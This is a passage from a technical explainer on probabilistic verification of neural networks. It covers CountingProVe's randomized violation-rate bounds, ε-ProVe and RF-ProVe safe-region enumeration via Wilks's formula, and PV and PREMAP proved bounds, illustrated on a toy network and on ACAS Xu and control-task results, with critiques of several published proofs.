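The argument holds wherever the cuts are made. Suppose a run on the toy network makes a bad first cut, at x2 = 1/2, and then counts exactly. All the violations are in the upper half, so the estimate (again without β) is 42.19% if the coin flip selects that half and 0 if it selects the other. The average is still 21.09%. But the minimum of 350 such runs will be 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound, unless all 350 flips select the upper half. Poor cuts spread the estimates out, and the more they spread, the further the minimum falls below the true rate.

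### The upper bound and the joint confidence

Marzari and colleagues get an upper bound by running the same algorithm on the safe inputs and subtracting the result from one. This bound is also wrong with probability at most 2^−βt.

They state that the resulting interval is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^−βt, which would be above 99%. The proof does not support this figure, because the lower and upper bounds can each be false with probability up to 1/128. By the union bound, which adds the two probabilities, the chance that at least one is false is at most 2/128, so the guaranteed confidence for the whole interval is 98.4%. Using 383 runs for each bound, instead of 350, would guarantee 99%.

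The chance of error matters more when a developer compares many networks. The intervals for property φ2 cover 34 networks and so have 68 bounds, whose error chances add up to 53%, so the guarantee allows up to a 53% chance that at least one interval is wrong. Because the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of runs, 637 runs per bound would give 99% confidence in all 68 at once.

### What determines the width

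The interval cannot be arbitrarily narrow. With perfect cuts, every run gives exactly 2^−β times the true value. The lower end is then 2^−β × V and the upper end is 1 − 2^−β × (1 − V), so the width is

1 − 2^−β

The rate V has cancelled out. In the toy example with β = 0.02, the interval would run from 20.80% to 22.18%, a width of 1.38 percentage points, and any other network would get the same width. Imperfect cuts make the interval wider on average.

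Marzari and colleagues varied β on Model_2_56, a network with two inputs and a true violation rate of 55.22%. They adjusted the number of runs to keep each bound's confidence at 99% or more.

| β | Runs | Interval | Width (points) | Width with perfect cuts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 1.38 | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.81 | 6.70 | 8 min |
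| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 64.96 | 64.64 | 32 s |

Most of the variation between the rows comes from the formula. At β = 1.5 the cuts were nearly perfect, but the interval was still too wide to be useful. The excess over the perfect width grows from 0.32 points with five runs to 1.99 points with 350, as expected, since the minimum of more runs tends to be lower. Gomes and colleagues noticed the same effect in their method.

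Lowering the confidence level saves time but does not narrow the interval. At β = 0.02, 137 runs, which give 85% confidence, took 14 minutes instead of 34, but the interval was 3.48 points wide. Changing the exact counter did not change the interval when the random seed stayed the same. On a five-input network, the complete verifier that had timed out after 24 hours finished in about three hours when it counted only in the final cells.

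Better cuts narrow the interval. With 500,000 samples per cut, the width on Model_2_56 was 13.8 points. It fell to 3.37 points with 1.5 million samples and to 2.24 points with 5 million, a run that took an hour.

Gomes and colleagues suggest another remedy: grouping the runs, averaging the estimates within each group and reporting the lowest average. The guarantee is the same, since a group's average has the same expected value as a single run. Nine runs per group would reduce the spread to about a third but take nine times the computation. CountingProVe instead takes the minimum over single runs. Averaging would not reduce the part of the width that comes from β.

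### Results on larger networks

The approach is most useful on networks with more inputs, where the exact counter timed out. For a network with ten inputs, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 74.25% and 77.23% after five hours. (The published table gives the width of this interval as 3.98 points, but its ends are 2.98 points apart.) Three five-input networks took about two hours each and gave intervals 3.6 to 4.8 points wide.

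On φ2, the 34 intervals had a mean width of 2.83 percentage points and took an average of 242 minutes each to compute. For network 2_7, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues convert the lower end to at least 23,547 violations on a grid with three decimal places, whereas a decision verifier returns only one. The actual number is far higher, because 23,547 is 2.35% of the 1,002,001 points on such a grid with two inputs, and all five inputs vary in φ2.

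Exact rates from ProVe_SLR are available for three of the networks, and all three fall inside their intervals:

| Network | Exact rate | CountingProVe interval | Rough prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.3% to 3.9% |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.10% to 2.7% |
| 5_8 | 2.2% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.0% to 4.7% |

The predictions in the last column come from a simple calculation of sampling error. If a cut uses k sampled violations, their median typically misjudges each half by about 1/√k of its size. Over s cuts the errors build up to about √(s/k), and the lowest of 350 runs will be about three times that far below the average. The φ2 experiments used 3 million samples per cut and 45 cuts. At a violation rate of 0.15%, about 4,500 of the samples are violations, so a run is typically off by 10% and the lowest of the 350 by 30%. That gives a lower end of 0.15% ×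 0.986 × 0.7, or 0.10%. The calculation assumes that the share of violations stays the same as the cells shrink, which is crude, but the results are close to the published ones. (It does less well on Model_2_56 with 500,000 samples per cut, where it predicts a width of about 4 points instead of 13.8.)

For the upper end, nearly all the samples are safe inputs, so the cuts are much more accurate, and the lowest run is only about 1.2% too low. β lowers the estimate by another 1.4%. Because the safe rate is close to 100%, these two reductions put the upper end about 2.5 percentage points above the true violation rate, however small that rate is.

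This is a serious limitation for networks that are nearly safe. For five ACAS Xu networks that satisfy another property, φ3, Marzari and colleagues list intervals that start at 0% and end between 2.26% and 2.88%. On φ2, network 3_3 got an interval of 0% to 2.54%, although α-β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that the network has no violations. Lowering the upper end to 0.1% for a safe network would require β below 0.00145, which takes about 4,850 runs for the same confidence, even with perfect cuts.

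The intervals also fail to rank the networks. The highest lower end among the 34 is 2.35%, for network 2_7, and the lowest upper end is 2.50%, for network 3_2. Every interval therefore contains all values between 2.35% and 2.50%, so the guarantee cannot show that any network has a lower violation rate than another. The lower ends alone put the three networks in the table in the right order, so they may be useful as estimates, but the stated confidence does not apply to that use.

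Marzari and colleagues reduced the running time by replacing the original exact counter with ProVe_SLR, a faster one that can handle larger final cells and so needs fewer cuts. The time to compute a lower bound fell by about 61% on average, and was between 45 and 59 minutes on the three networks in the table. The bounds were no tighter overall, at 1.28%, 0.10% and 1.76%. Sampling probably accounted for most of the computation in the original φ2 experiments. Each end of an interval required 3 million samples for each of 45 cuts in 350 runs, or about 47 billion evaluations of the network, far more than plain random sampling needs for an interval of the same width.

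### The polynomial-time claim

Marzari and colleagues state that CountingProVe can run in time polynomial in the instance size N. They assume that the sample size and the time limit for the exact counter are polynomial in N, and that every cut shrinks the problem by at least a fixed fraction. After a number of cuts proportional to log N, the final cell has constant size, so even an exponential-time verifier can handle it.

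A median cut halves the violations but may not shrink the cell as much as required, because the kept side can be almost as large as the whole cell. For example, if all the violations have x1 above 0.99, a cut along x1 leaves more than 99% of the cell on one side. The algorithm would need an extra rule to ensure that cells shrink enough.

When Marzari and colleagues choose the number of cuts, they take N to be the number of grid points in the region. N grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and testing every point also takes time polynomial in N. A stronger claim is possible because the number of cuts grows only with the logarithm of N. A grid with 1,000 values for each of five inputs needs about 50 halvings to get down to a single point, and ten inputs need about 100. If every cut did halve the cell, the running time would be polynomial in the size of the network and the number of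 inputs.

But a fast run may not produce a useful bound. When the final cell contains only a few grid points, many of the possible final cells contain no violations, so the minimum over 350 runs is almost certain to be 0. In one experiment on Model_2_56, Marzari and colleagues made 22 cuts, which gives 4,194,304 equally likely final cells. A grid with three decimal places has only 1,002,001 points, so at least three quarters of those cells would be empty. Yet the reported lower bound was 53.77%, so the counter must have measured volume or used a much finer grid in the final cells.

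The polynomial-time claim is therefore compatible with the hardness of approximate counting. Marzari notes in his thesis that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the number of safe inputs within a constant factor. CountingProVe is randomized and, more importantly, its estimate is not guaranteed to be close to the true rate. A program that always prints 0 also gives a correct lower bound in polynomial time, and the evidence that CountingProVe does better comes from the experiments.

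Later work from the same line of research bounds the error in both directions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. They estimate what fraction of the space of possible memory states leads to a violation, and require the estimate to be within a chosen distance ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. They compute the estimate from random samples, without coin-flip splitting or a final exact count.

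## Labelling regions safe or unsafe from samples

Building a shield takes a map of the violations, not just their rate. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore posed the AllDNN-Verification problem. It takes the same network, region and output condition as #DNN-Verification, but asks for the set of safe inputs itself instead of a count. (Other groups study the same problem under the name "preimage", which means the set of inputs that a function maps to given outputs.)

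The map also bounds the violation rate. If a list of non-overlapping boxes contains only safe inputs, their total volume is a lower bound on the safe rate, which gives an upper bound on the violation rate. A complete map would give the exact count, so producing one is at least as hard as counting. Marzari and colleagues relax the problem by asking for boxes with sides of at least ε that lie inside the safe set and cover as much of it as possible. In the toy network, safe inputs fill 78.9% of the square. The safe cells that the exact counter found down to side 1/8 form such a list and cover 76.6% of the square.

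### How ε-ProVe labels a cell

The algorithm, ε-ProVe, finds its boxes by random sampling and does not use a verifier. It first adds an output to the network that is negative for violations and zero or more for safe inputs. For the toy network this would be 1/4 − y. Starting with the whole region, it then repeats three steps:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly at random from the cell and compute the new output for each.
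2. If all n inputs are safe, label the cell safe. If all n are violations, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the cell in two and test both parts, unless it has already reached the smallest size, with sides of length ε.

The smallest cells with mixed samples stay unlabelled and do not count towards the safe area.

The range of sampled outputs always lies inside the true range, whereas bound propagation gives a range that contains the true one. Bound propagation left the lower half of the toy square undecided, but ε-ProVe would label it safe at the first attempt because every sample from it is safe. ε-ProVe never cuts a cell that is entirely safe, but it can label a cell safe when it contains unsafe inputs.

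Suppose a cut on the toy network produces the cell with x1 between 0 and 0.26 and x2 between 1/2 and 1. The only violations are in the top right corner, in a triangle with two sides of length 0.01 that fills 0.038% of the cell. With 3,500 samples, the algorithm has a 26% chance of missing the triangle and labelling the cell safe.

### Wilks's formula

The guarantee comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (Porter, 2019) describes the result's recent popularity in the nuclear industry, where analysts use it to set limits that are conservative with a known confidence.

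The version needed here takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the share of a cell that is safe. One random input is safe with probability p, so n independent inputs are all safe with probability pⁿ. If p is below some required level R, then pⁿ is below Rⁿ. A cell that is less than R safe therefore passes the test with probability below Rⁿ, and

confidence that at least a fraction R of the cell is safe = 1 − Rⁿ

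Marzari and colleagues use n = 3,500 and R = 0.995, which gives Rⁿ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so a cell with more than 0.5% violations passes less than once in 42 million tests. The formula does not depend on the network's size or number of inputs, so 3,500 samples are enough whether a cell has two inputs or 22.

A map has many cells, and the guarantee should hold for all of them together. If m cells each have confidence 1 − Rⁿ and the samples are independent, the joint confidence is at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. To reach a joint confidence α, the algorithm needs

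n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

For α = 99.9% and m = 10,000 this gives 3,216 samples per cell, so 3,500 leaves some room.

The theorem sets m to the number of safe cells or the number of unsafe cells that the algorithm returns, whichever is larger. That seems to be a mistake, because every tested cell is a chance for a false label. If a network's violations were spread so evenly that every cell, however small, was just under 99.5% safe, then any cell labelled safe would be mislabelled. The algorithm might test half a million cells and return one, and with m = 1 the theorem would give that wrong label a confidence of 99.999998%.

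The correction requires few extra samples. The experiments allowed up to 18 cuts in a row, so there are at most 524,287 cells to test. With 3,500 samples in each, the joint confidence is at least 98.7% instead of the stated 99.9%, and 4,010 samples would restore 99.9%. Marzari and colleagues also suggest setting m to the maximum total number of cuts, which is nearly right because it is about half the maximum number of tests. Their other suggestion, to keep doubling a guess for m until it exceeds the number of returned cells, has the problem described above.

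### The safety guarantee

Under the safety part of the theorem, which also has a coverage part, violations make up at most a fraction 1 − R of each cell labelled safe, with probability α. With the published settings, up to 0.5% of each such cell may violate the property, so we should multiply the total volume of these cells by 0.995 to bound the safe rate.

This tolerance matters most for networks that are nearly safe. If violations fill 0.01% of the region, 3,500 samples from the whole region have a 70% chance of missing them all. ε-ProVe then returns a single box labelled safe, which the theorem allows, but the output gives no sign that violations exist.

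The formula also bounds only the volume of the missed violations, so their outputs may be far beyond the permitted limit. Marzari examines this problem in his thesis. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, all inputs within distance g/L of the worst one have outputs within g of the worst output. A random sample is likely to include one of these inputs if they fill enough of the cell, but in d input dimensions their volume shrinks like (g/L)ᵈ, so the resulting bound on the worst output is weak when d is large.

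Marzari also tries extrapolating from the most extreme sampled values. On the small network he uses to compare interval and linear bounds, 10,000 samples gave a range of −32.82 to 18.8, while the exact range is −33 to 18.9. Extrapolation widened the sampled range to between −34.02 and 18.83, which still falls short of the true maximum. He prefers to sample the ranges of the hidden units and use them to tighten linear bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies Wilks's formula to these sampled ranges, which again hold only for a fraction R of the inputs.

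### The coverage guarantee

Labelling nothing safe would satisfy the safety half, so the theorem also needs a guarantee that the algorithm finds most of the safe area. Scale the region so that every input runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the safe set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, for some whole number k. Then, with probability α, the returned cells cover at least this share of the safe set:

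((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

A box of side kε may not line up with the algorithm's grid. In each dimension it can lose up to one grid step at each end, which leaves at least k − 2 of its k steps.

The argument also requires R > 1 − εᵈ. Under Wilks's formula, a cell labelled unsafe can still be safe on up to a fraction 1 − R of its volume. A small safe cell, with volume εᵈ, can therefore disappear from the map if the algorithm labels a larger cell around it unsafe. To prevent this, εᵈ must exceed 1 − R.

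With R = 0.995 and five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, ε must be greater than 0.005^(1/5), or about 0.35. The theorem needs k to be at least 3, but a box of side 3 × 0.35 does not fit in a region of side 1, so the coverage half gives no guarantee at these settings. In terms of volume, the smallest cell must fill more than 0.5% of the region. Regardless of the number of inputs, this allows at most seven halvings, whereas the experiments went up to 18 cuts deep.

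Finer cells would require a much higher R. For five inputs and ε = 1/8, R must exceed about 0.99997, which takes roughly 590,000 samples per cell. Even if the whole region were safe, the guaranteed coverage would be only (6/8)⁵, or 24%.

The proof also assumes that every cut divides a cell into parts that are not too unequal. In the main experiments, the algorithm cut where it could best separate safe samples from violations, which may leave very thin slices. This does not affect the safety guarantee, because each new cell gets fresh samples, but the evidence for good coverage has to come from the experiments.

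### What ε-ProVe found

Marzari and colleagues compared the safe area found by ε-ProVe with an exact count on networks with two inputs and with a random sample of a million inputs on larger networks. The robot navigation networks (MN) have 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe area found | Reference safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
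| Model_2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Model_2_68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| MN_1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sample) | 60.6 s |
| MN_2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% (sample) | 0.4 s |
| MN_3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% (sample) | 75.5 s |

The exact counts took more than three hours each. They differ slightly from those in the earlier counting paper, which correspond to safe rates of 79.22% and 44.78% for the first two networks. On Model_2_20, ε-ProVe found more than 99% of the safe area. After the 0.5% allowance, its result guarantees a safe rate of at least 78.1%, and so a violation rate of at most 21.9%. The exact violation rate is 20.9%.

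On the navigation networks, the map misses only about three percentage points, even though 18 cuts are too few to cut each of the 22 inputs once. A few of the inputs probably determine most of the outcome. For MN_2, a formal verifier confirmed that the network has no violations, which sampling alone could not have shown.

An exact counter also checked each of the 252 boxes for Model_2_68. It found no violations in 250 of them, and violation rates of 0.031% and 0.049% in the other two. Marzari and colleagues compare these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but the permitted rate, 1 − R, is 0.5%, so both boxes passed by a wider margin than the paper states. These two boxes are tiny, and the violations in them fill about five billionths of the square. The labels were far more accurate than the theorem requires, at least on this network.

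The choice of cuts strongly affects the map. For ACAS Xu network 2_1 and property φ2, the usual rule produced 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the region in under half a minute. When the algorithm instead picked an input at random and cut at the median of the safe samples, it produced 22,853 boxes covering 83%.

### Fewer boxes with RF-ProVe

A list of thousands of boxes is hard to interpret and slow for a shield to search. Marzari writes in his thesis that ε-ProVe often returns very fragmented maps and can run out of memory. It builds a single tree of cuts, so an early cut in a poor place divides every safe area it crosses, and later cuts cannot rejoin the pieces.

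RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, builds many small trees and collects the best boxes from all of them. The name refers to random forests, a standard machine learning method that combines many decision trees. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs from the whole region and use the network to label each one.
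2. Train decision trees on random resamples of these inputs, with at most five cuts on any path. Each tree divides the region into boxes, and the algorithm keeps those whose training inputs are all safe.
3. Accept a box if it already contains at least n training inputs. Otherwise draw n new inputs from it, and accept the box only if all of them are safe.
4. After each tree, remove boxes that lie inside other boxes and estimate the coverage from a fresh sample. Stop when the estimate reaches the target.

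Wilks's formula gives the number of inputs to sample as n = ln δ / ln R, where δ is the chance of error. For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379, rounded up.

Boxes from different trees may overlap, so the sum of their volumes is no longer a valid bound. On the toy network, the boxes x2 ≤ 5/8 and x1 ≤ 1/4 contain only safe inputs and together cover 91% of the safe area. But their volumes add up to 87.5% of the square, more than the true safe rate of 78.9%.

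Overlap also breaks a step in the proof. The theorem states that violations make up at most 1 − R of the whole returned area, but the proof adds the boxes' volumes as if the boxes did not overlap. If two boxes of equal size share 90% of their volume, and violations make up 0.5% of each box, all outside the overlap, then violations make up 0.91% of the combined area.

The stated confidence has two further problems. First, Wilks's formula requires a box that was fixed before the samples were drawn, but a decision tree chooses each box because its training inputs are all of one kind, so those inputs cannot also serve as an independent test. Step 3 exempts boxes with at least 1,379 of the 20,000 training inputs, or about 7% of the region, so the largest boxes skip the fresh test. Second, δ applies to each box separately. Marzari and colleagues say that testing 1,024 boxes takes under 1.5 million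 samples, which matches 1,379 per box. At that setting, the permitted chances of error add up to more than 100%. Drawing 2,761 fresh inputs from every box would solve both problems and give 99.9% confidence in all 1,024 at once.

The coverage theorem again does not apply to the settings used. It requires enough training inputs for every box of side 1/32 to receive more than n of them on average. A network with two inputs has 1,024 such boxes, so the training set would need more than 1.4 million inputs. Even a network with one input would need over 44,000. The coverage figures therefore rely on direct estimates from 10,000 test inputs, which are typically accurate to within about a percentage point. They may be slightly too high, since the algorithm stops at the first estimate that reaches the target.

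The experiments compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with the method from *PREMAP* (2024), which returns only boxes that it has proved correct. RF-ProVe returned far fewer boxes than ε-ProVe. The tasks were aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS), balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and an aerospace control task called DubinsRejoin. In each task, the methods mapped the inputs for which the network chooses a particular action.

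| Task (target coverage) | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (90%) | 15 boxes, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122 boxes, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15 boxes, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart (75%) | 66 boxes, 75.5%, 32 s | 72 boxes, 76.5%, 2 s | 22 boxes, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing (75%) | 97 boxes, 75.1%, 85 s | 440 boxes, 76.5%, 12 s | 42 boxes, 75.6%, 59 s |
| DubinsRejoin (90%) | 1,002 boxes, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929 boxes, 85.0%, 260 s | 136 boxes, 90.1%, 66 s |

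Only RF-ProVe reached the target on DubinsRejoin, where ε-ProVe had memory problems. RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe on the pole and spacecraft tasks, although the paper reports that it took less computation time across all tasks. The measured share of wrong inputs was at most 0.3%, so the gaps in the proof did not push it above the 0.5% allowance in these tests.

The fresh test in step 3 accounts for much of this accuracy. When Marzari and colleagues left it out, the share of wrongly labelled inputs rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on both the spacecraft task and DubinsRejoin, and the number of boxes more than doubled. On the pole task, the share rose only from 0.3% to 0.39%. On synthetic problems with up to 30 input variables, with the allowance relaxed to 5%, RF-ProVe's coverage stayed above 75% and its error below 5%.

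*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) builds a robot's safety layer directly from sampled regions. Other later work uses sampling only to suggest where to look. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a method like RF-ProVe to find violations for training and leaves the final guarantee to a formal verifier. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also builds trees from samples, but then computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe.

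## Proved lower and upper bounds from dividing the region

Sampled labels can be wrong, and exact counts can take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Proved bounds keep the certainty of an exact count but give up its exactness. The program cuts the region into cells and applies bound propagation to each one. If it proves that every input in a cell is a violation, the cell's volume counts towards a lower bound on the violation rate. If it proves that every input is safe, the cell's volume comes off the upper bound. For a region with volume 1,

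lower bound = total volume of the cells proved to be in violation

upper bound = 1 − total volume of the cells proved safe

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the volume of the undecided cells. Both bounds hold however many cells remain undecided, so the user can stop the program once the gap is small enough for the decision at hand.

The bounds have no chance of error, so they all hold at once when a developer compares many networks. With CountingProVe, the small chances of error add up across the networks. However, nobody can say in advance how long it will take to bring the lower and upper bounds within a given gap.

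### The toy network on 16 cells

The toy network outputs y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square, and an output above 1/4 is a violation. Suppose we cut the square into 16 equal cells and the program decides each cell exactly:

| | x1 from 0 to 1/4 | x1 from 1/4 to 1/2 | x1 from 1/2 to 3/4 | x1 from 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 from 3/4 to 1 | safe | mixed | mixed (one corner) | violating |
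| x2 from 1/2 to 3/4 | safe | safe | mixed | mixed |
| x2 from 1/4 to 1/2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| x2 from 0 to 1/4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

There are 11 safe cells, one violating cell and four mixed ones. The violation rate is therefore between 1/16 and 5/16, or 6.25% and 31.25%. The true rate is 21.09%. Although these bounds are wide, a developer can already use them to reject the network if the highest acceptable rate is 5%, or to approve it if that rate is one third. If the limit is 20%, the program has to continue, because 20% lies between the bounds.

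One of the mixed cells contains only one allowed input, its lower left corner (1/2, 3/4), where y is exactly 1/4. A single point has no area, so counting the whole cell as violating would correctly raise the lower bound to 1/8. Bound propagation includes a cell's edges, so a program that has to prove y > 1/4 leaves this cell undecided. After the program cuts the cell into quarters, three of them are violating and only the one with the corner remains undecided.

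Real bounds are looser than exact decisions, but on this grid the difference is small. Plain intervals are enough to prove all 11 safe cells safe. They fail on the violating cell, where they put y between 1/4 and 1, and the lower end is not above 1/4. Linear bounds succeed there. On that cell ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/8, which gives

y ≥ x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 9/8 ≥ 3/8

With linear bounds, then, the program reaches the same result as with exact decisions. With intervals alone, the lower bound would still be zero.

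### ProbabilityBounds

PV, short for "probabilistic verification", is a program by Boetius and colleagues that works this way. The final version of their paper appeared as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025). The core of PV is an algorithm named ProbabilityBounds. It starts with the whole region as a single undecided cell and with the bounds 0 and 1, and then repeats five steps:

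1. Select the N undecided cells with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on all N cells at once, using CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation.
3. Remove every cell that the bounds settle.
4. Add the probability of the newly settled cells to the lower bound or subtract it from the upper bound.
5. Cut each remaining cell of the batch in two and put the halves back on the list.

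A cell's probability depends on how the user weights the inputs. With uniform weights, it is the cell's share of the volume. PV runs ProbabilityBounds for one or more probabilities in parallel and stops once the bounds prove or disprove a stated condition, for example that the violation rate is at most 5%.

The program takes the heaviest cells first because settling one of them would narrow the gap between the bounds the most. With uniform weights and cuts in the middle, this rule changes little, because every cut halves a cell's volume. The heaviest cells are then those with the fewest cuts, so the program works through the region level by level. The rule matters more when some inputs are much more likely than others.

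A yes-or-no verifier needs a different order from a counter, because it can stop at the first violation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, a verifier that first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a violation. This order made it up to 80 times faster than earlier verifiers on one set of image classifiers. The gain was largest where a violation existed, since a verifier that finds none has to go through all the subproblems anyway. A counter always has to go through them all, so finding a violation early doesn't shorten its search.

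The choice of cut has a large effect. In the toy cell with x1 between 3/4 and 1 and x2 between 1/2 and 3/4, both hidden units are always on, so y = 2·x2 − 1 and the border between safe and violating inputs is the horizontal line x2 = 5/8. Halving x1 would leave two mixed cells, while halving x2 separates the safe inputs from the violations. PV usually tries every possible cut with plain intervals, which take little computation, and picks the one that brings one of the halves closest to being settled. Halving x1 gives both halves an output range of −1/8 to 5/8, which extends 3/8 above and below the limit. Halving x2 gives the lower half a range of −1/4 to 1/2, which exceeds the limit by only 1/4. PV therefore cuts x2, and CROWN then proves the lower half safe.

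### Why the bounds are true and when they meet

The cells do not overlap, and those the program has proved to be in violation lie inside the violation set, so their total probability cannot exceed the violation rate. Likewise, the total probability of the cells proved safe cannot exceed the safe rate, so the violation rate is at least zero and at most one minus that total. These bounds hold after every step, for any order of cells and any choice of cuts, provided that the output bounds are valid and the arithmetic is exact. Boetius and colleagues note that their program does not yet account for rounding errors.

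For the two bounds to converge to the true rate, more has to hold:

- The output bounds must close in on the true output as a cell shrinks to a point. Plain intervals do this, and Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN does too.
- The cutting rule must keep returning to every input dimension, so that cells shrink in all directions.
- The selection rule must eventually reach every undecided cell with positive probability, which heaviest-first selection does.
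- Inputs whose output is exactly on the threshold must have probability zero.

Given these conditions, the program eventually settles a cell around any input whose output is not exactly on the threshold. The cells containing that input keep shrinking and their output bounds keep tightening until the bounds lie entirely on one side of the threshold. Only inputs whose output is exactly on the threshold can stay undecided forever, and these have total probability zero. In the toy network, they form two line segments, which have no area.

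The last condition fails if the output is flat at exactly the threshold value over part of the region. For example, suppose a network with one input x between 0 and 1 computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and the safety condition is y ≤ 0. Every input is safe because y is always 0. But on a cell of width w, interval arithmetic puts y between −w and w. The upper end is positive for every cell, so the program proves no cell safe, and the bounds stay at 0% and 100% however long it runs. Linear bounds would cancel the two terms here, but the theorem has to cover intervals as well. Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold by a tiny amount. A network has only finitely many flat pieces, so there is always a nearby threshold that differs from the output on all of them.

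A similar problem arises when PV checks whether the violation rate is below a limit. If the rate and the limit are both exactly 5%, the bounds may keep approaching 5% from both sides without PV ever returning an answer. Changing the limit slightly solves this problem too.

PV's usual cutting rule does not satisfy the second condition, because it may ignore an input that never looks promising. Always cutting the longest side satisfies the condition but is slower in practice. Cutting the longest side only at every k-th cut restores the guarantee and slows the method only slightly. The published experiments used the usual rule alone, so the convergence theorem does not cover them, although their bounds are still true.

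### Speed on small problems

Boetius and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu robustness experiment of Converse and colleagues with 25 reference inputs and five advisories, which makes 125 problems. ProbabilityBounds took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. SpaceScanner averaged 33 minutes.

The comparison is not exact, because the original reference inputs were not available and Boetius and colleagues drew new ones at random. But the hardware favoured SpaceScanner, which used 46 threads of a server processor, while ProbabilityBounds ran on a four-core desktop processor from 2013 without a graphics card. The choice of reference inputs is unlikely to explain a difference of almost a factor of 100.

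Boxes also suit networks with many hidden units and few inputs. In one fairness test with four inputs, PV's running time hardly changed between networks with ten hidden units and networks with 10,000. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the larger networks did not have a more complicated border. The number of inputs matters much more. In the same series, PV finished within half an hour for up to seven inputs but needed more than an hour for eight.

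### Using part of a cell

ProbabilityBounds uses CROWN's linear bounds only to decide whether a whole cell is safe or in violation. The same bounds contain more information than that. On the whole toy square, with the best slopes, they are

x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 3/2 ≤ y ≤ 3·x2/2 − x1/2

The left-hand side is above 1/4 in a triangle at the top right corner with an area of 1/24, so every input in this triangle is a proved violation. The right-hand side is above 1/4 on two thirds of the square, so the remaining third is proved safe. These bounds put the violation rate between 4.2% and 66.7% before the first cut, when ProbabilityBounds would still report 0% to 100%.

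The method in *PREMAP* applies this idea to every cell. Its lower linear bounds cut a polytope out of each cell that lies entirely inside the set of interest, and its upper bounds give a polytope that contains all of that set within the cell. The union over all cells is a map with proved inner and outer limits. (The pieces that PREMAP returned in the comparison with RF-ProVe are polytopes of this kind, not boxes.)

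A yes-or-no verifier chooses slopes to get the tightest bound at the worst input, while PREMAP chooses them to make the inner polytope as large as possible or the outer one as small as possible. In the toy square, changing the slope for the second unit from 1 to 0 turns the upper bound into (x1 + x2)/2, and the part that might be in violation grows from two thirds to seven eighths. PREMAP draws sample inputs from the cell and adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the number of samples inside an inner polytope or lower the number inside an outer one. This count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so PREMAP uses a smooth substitute that also credits samples for being close to the polytope.

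PREMAP also uses samples to choose cells and cuts. At each step, it splits the cell with the largest estimated volume between the polytope and the true set. This works better than using the cell's total volume, since a large cell may already be almost fully mapped. To choose a cut, PREMAP tries splitting on each input and compares the resulting polytopes. The improved choice of cuts halved the time an earlier version of the program needed to reach the same precision.

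This sampling does not affect the proof that the polytopes are correct, because a poor sample leads only to a poor choice of slope or cut. Turning the polytopes into a violation rate is harder, because computing their exact volumes takes a lot of computation. PREMAP's method for checking whether a property holds on a required share of the inputs is sound only if the final volume is exact. If that volume is also estimated by sampling, the polytopes are still proved correct, but the violation rate is only an estimate.

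PREMAP's successor, PREMAP2, shows this distinction by adding confidence intervals for the volumes. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. PREMAP2 computes tighter bounds, chooses its splits more carefully and skips time-consuming optimisation where it can. On control tasks it was at least ten times faster than PREMAP. It can also handle convolutional networks, which are the usual type for images and have far more hidden units. One application is patch attacks, in which a sticker or a sunbeam covers part of a traffic sign. The input region then consists of every possible pattern of pixels inside the patch. Within the time limit, PREMAP2 completed three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP.

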